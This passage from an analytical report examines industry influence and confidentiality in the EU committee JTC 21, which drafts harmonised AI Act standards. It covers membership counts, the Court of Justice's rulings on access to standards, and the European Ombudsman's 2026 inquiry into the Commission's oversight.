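Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched its own questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, it found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, which seems to contradict the 55% figure.

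The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the same people could produce either one depending on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with industry because they do not have to declare whose interests they are paid to represent. But a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire could honestly tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had done so, only 54 of its 143 people would count as industry, and the other 62% would not.

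The samples also differ. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, puts the number above 300. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57, and industry would lose its majority if fewer than 22 of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies. If there were 300, the search missed 157, and industry would lose its majority if fewer than 72 of them did.

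Corporate Europe Observatory's method may have favoured consultants, because they, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising committee work on LinkedIn. The Observatory saw no reason to think the method favoured any group. The questionnaire is harder to check, though, because its results are on an internal platform that needs a login and the Commission's summary omits the number of replies and the size of each category.

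#### Numbers and influence

Even a perfect count would not show who has influence, because national standards bodies hold the votes and the European groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have none. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies dominated the few national AI committees that publish their membership. In Britain, 2 of the 89 committee members came from civil society, and in the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.

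A multinational can also join the national body in every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled that experts from different countries who worked for the same company defended each other's comments. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. These accounts are only testimony, some of it anonymous, but the membership rules make them plausible.

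Gornet's interviews with JTC 21 experts support the point about resources. Experts from large companies tend to work in teams, whereas academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part. Those differences matter a lot when a draft attracts hundreds of comments that someone has to read. Galvagna had heard about similar barriers two years earlier, but from only a small number of interviewees, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts were generally not public. The secrecy that critics complain about therefore makes their complaint harder to research.

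Industry does not always prevail, however. A small-business association convenes the group that drafts the risk management standard, and the trade unions' confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning.

The strongest counterexample comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's own report. An expert who worked on both the European and the international standards told the group that large American technology companies had pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and the companies lost, partly because of how the international standard defines risk. A definition can therefore be settled in private and still go against the largest companies involved. But the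 public learned about this dispute from a campaign group's anonymous source, and minutes would have been better evidence.

### What the committee keeps private

Two sets of rules keep JTC 21's work out of public view. CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations provide that working documents "should not be made available" outside the bodies taking part. Their code of conduct, as quoted in the Commission's reply, forbids participants to reveal anyone's identity or affiliation when using information that is not in the official minutes, unless they have consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a shorter version without those conditions.

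In practice, people seem to read the code more broadly. A participant from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the confidentiality rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee. The internal platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so even members may not know who the others work for.

There are decent reasons for some of this. Experts may speak more frankly and change their minds more easily if they won't be quoted. CEN and CENELEC sell standards, and a free draft could compete with the finished product. The Commission has cited data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding minutes and participant lists. But the British and Dutch committees show that a standards body can publish participants' affiliations and still do its work.

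Outsiders' main chance to take part is the public enquiry, when anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member can comment on a draft, even without belonging to the national standards body. ETUC warns that some national deadlines fall before the European one. Someone reading the risk management draft during the enquiry can see that it sets no acceptable levels of risk, but cannot tell from it whether anyone had proposed levels or who objected to them.

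### Two court judgments

Standards bodies are private organisations, so it was long unclear how far public-law duties applied to their work. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about building materials, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. The Court also held that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the finished text complies with the law.

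Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided in March 2024, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law.

That did not put every standard online, and readers still have to apply for copies, as the European Commission's *Your confirmatory application for access to documents under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025) illustrates. The applicant asked for a list of standards in May 2024, had to ask again in November, and received the Commission's decision the following year.

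Vendors also still sell standards. In June 2026, a catalogue offered CEN's quality management standard, EN 18286, as a paid download. The Commission says a standard becomes part of EU law when its reference appears in the Official Journal. The reference for EN 18286 appeared there in October 2026, so people should now be able to get the standard from the Commission by citing the 2024 judgment.

Neither judgment makes the drafting process public. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, so the public interest recognised in *Public.Resource.Org* does not extend to them. It adds that it must refuse access because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission's reading of the judgment is possible, but it is not the only one. In a 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission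 ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

As a result, citizens can read the rule but not the arguments behind it, so they cannot tell whether the committee considered a stricter version. That may not matter when the rule sets the dimensions of a plug, but it matters more when the rule affects how much discrimination a company may tolerate.

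### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory first questioned the Commission in December 2024. The European Commission (2025) replied that it was much more involved in this work than usual, but was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. In May 2025 the group asked for experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafts the risk management standard. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations.

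By then the group had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to do four things:

- publish the experts' affiliations
- make consultants declare their interests and clients
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance of interests on the committee

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her letter, published by the European Ombudsman as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a list of documents she wanted to inspect. She observed that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also found the Commission's denial of responsibility hard to reconcile with recent case law.

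#### The Commission's defence

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the group had quoted it incompletely, and accepted that the Commission had a central role before, during and after the drafting. It pointed to four safeguards: monitoring, the public enquiry, its own assessment before citation, and formal objections afterwards. As part of the monitoring, the standards bodies must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

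It also defended industry's part in the work because companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. To help others take part, the EU gives the four representative groups regular funding, including an average of €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. These sums cover all their work on standards, not only AI.

The Commission refused to apply its expert-group rules to JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and therefore much of the expertise.

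This is a good objection to copying the rules in full, but it doesn't apply to the group's narrower requests, because publishing the name of an engineer's employer excludes nobody. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Critics can find gaps in the four safeguards too. Monitoring reassures the public only if the public can see its results. A comment at the enquiry stage comes after the committee has chosen its approach. The Commission assesses whether a standard meets legal requirements, which doesn't help much if the requirement is only that risk be "acceptable". A rejected job applicant cannot lodge a formal objection.

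The applicant could still go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to interpret a cited standard. Together, the safeguards are probably quite good at catching a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are weaker when neither the standard nor the Act addresses a point.

#### The decision

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified its oversight and inclusion efforts, but that transparency remained an open question. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies.

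The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with these suggestions.

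Both sides can cite the decision. It counts strongly against the claim that the Commission has abandoned its responsibilities, because the Ombudsman inspected internal documents that the public has not seen. But it concerned the Commission's conduct, and an institution can act properly within a system that keeps too much private. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN or CENELEC, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

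### Which terms fit the charge

The term "acceptable risk" hides a dispute, at least in effect. The public cannot see the committee's minutes or the file that records each provider's risk limit, though an authority can demand the file.

The idea that vague wording hides a dispute partly fits the term "independent evaluation". Developers and evaluators settle what independence means in their contracts, without a vote or consultation. However, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their main terms, and critics could attack the limits on access within days. Findings that an evaluator may not publish are harder to scrutinise than those terms.

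The coverage of fundamental rights under systemic risk is a mixed case for a different reason. The drafting was fairly open, and anyone could compare the Code's published drafts and see that risks to rights were made optional and then returned to the compulsory process. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in taking part, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, although it objected that providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The charge that vague wording hides a dispute applies better to the next stage, when a provider decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model and reports this mainly to the AI Office.

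"Safety component" does not fit. Many companies found the definition too unclear, but elected legislators changed it themselves and published the result. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). Some of the bargaining took place in private, and the outcome may be too lax or too strict, but the legislators still have to answer for it.

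None of this proves that anyone chose vague words in order to avoid scrutiny. For "acceptable risk", the records most likely to show intent are these:

- **The committee's replies to comments.** In late 2025 the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. If one of them proposed a maximum difference in error rates, the group's reason for rejecting it would be revealing.
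- **Minutes of the working group.** They might show whether members thought a limit was impossible, unlawful or merely inconvenient.
- **Employers and clients.** An objection to a limit means something different if it comes from a company whose product would fail it.
- **Companies' internal papers.** The clearest evidence would be a memo that calls a limit workable, written by a company that told the committee it was not.

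The minutes could also show that members left out a limit because they thought they had to, since the Commission's checklist discourages standards from interpreting legal requirements. In that case, the responsibility lies more with the public authorities that could have set one.

CEN and CENELEC could publish the comments and replies once the Commission has cited a standard. Experts could still argue in private while drafting, but they would know that others would eventually read their reasons.
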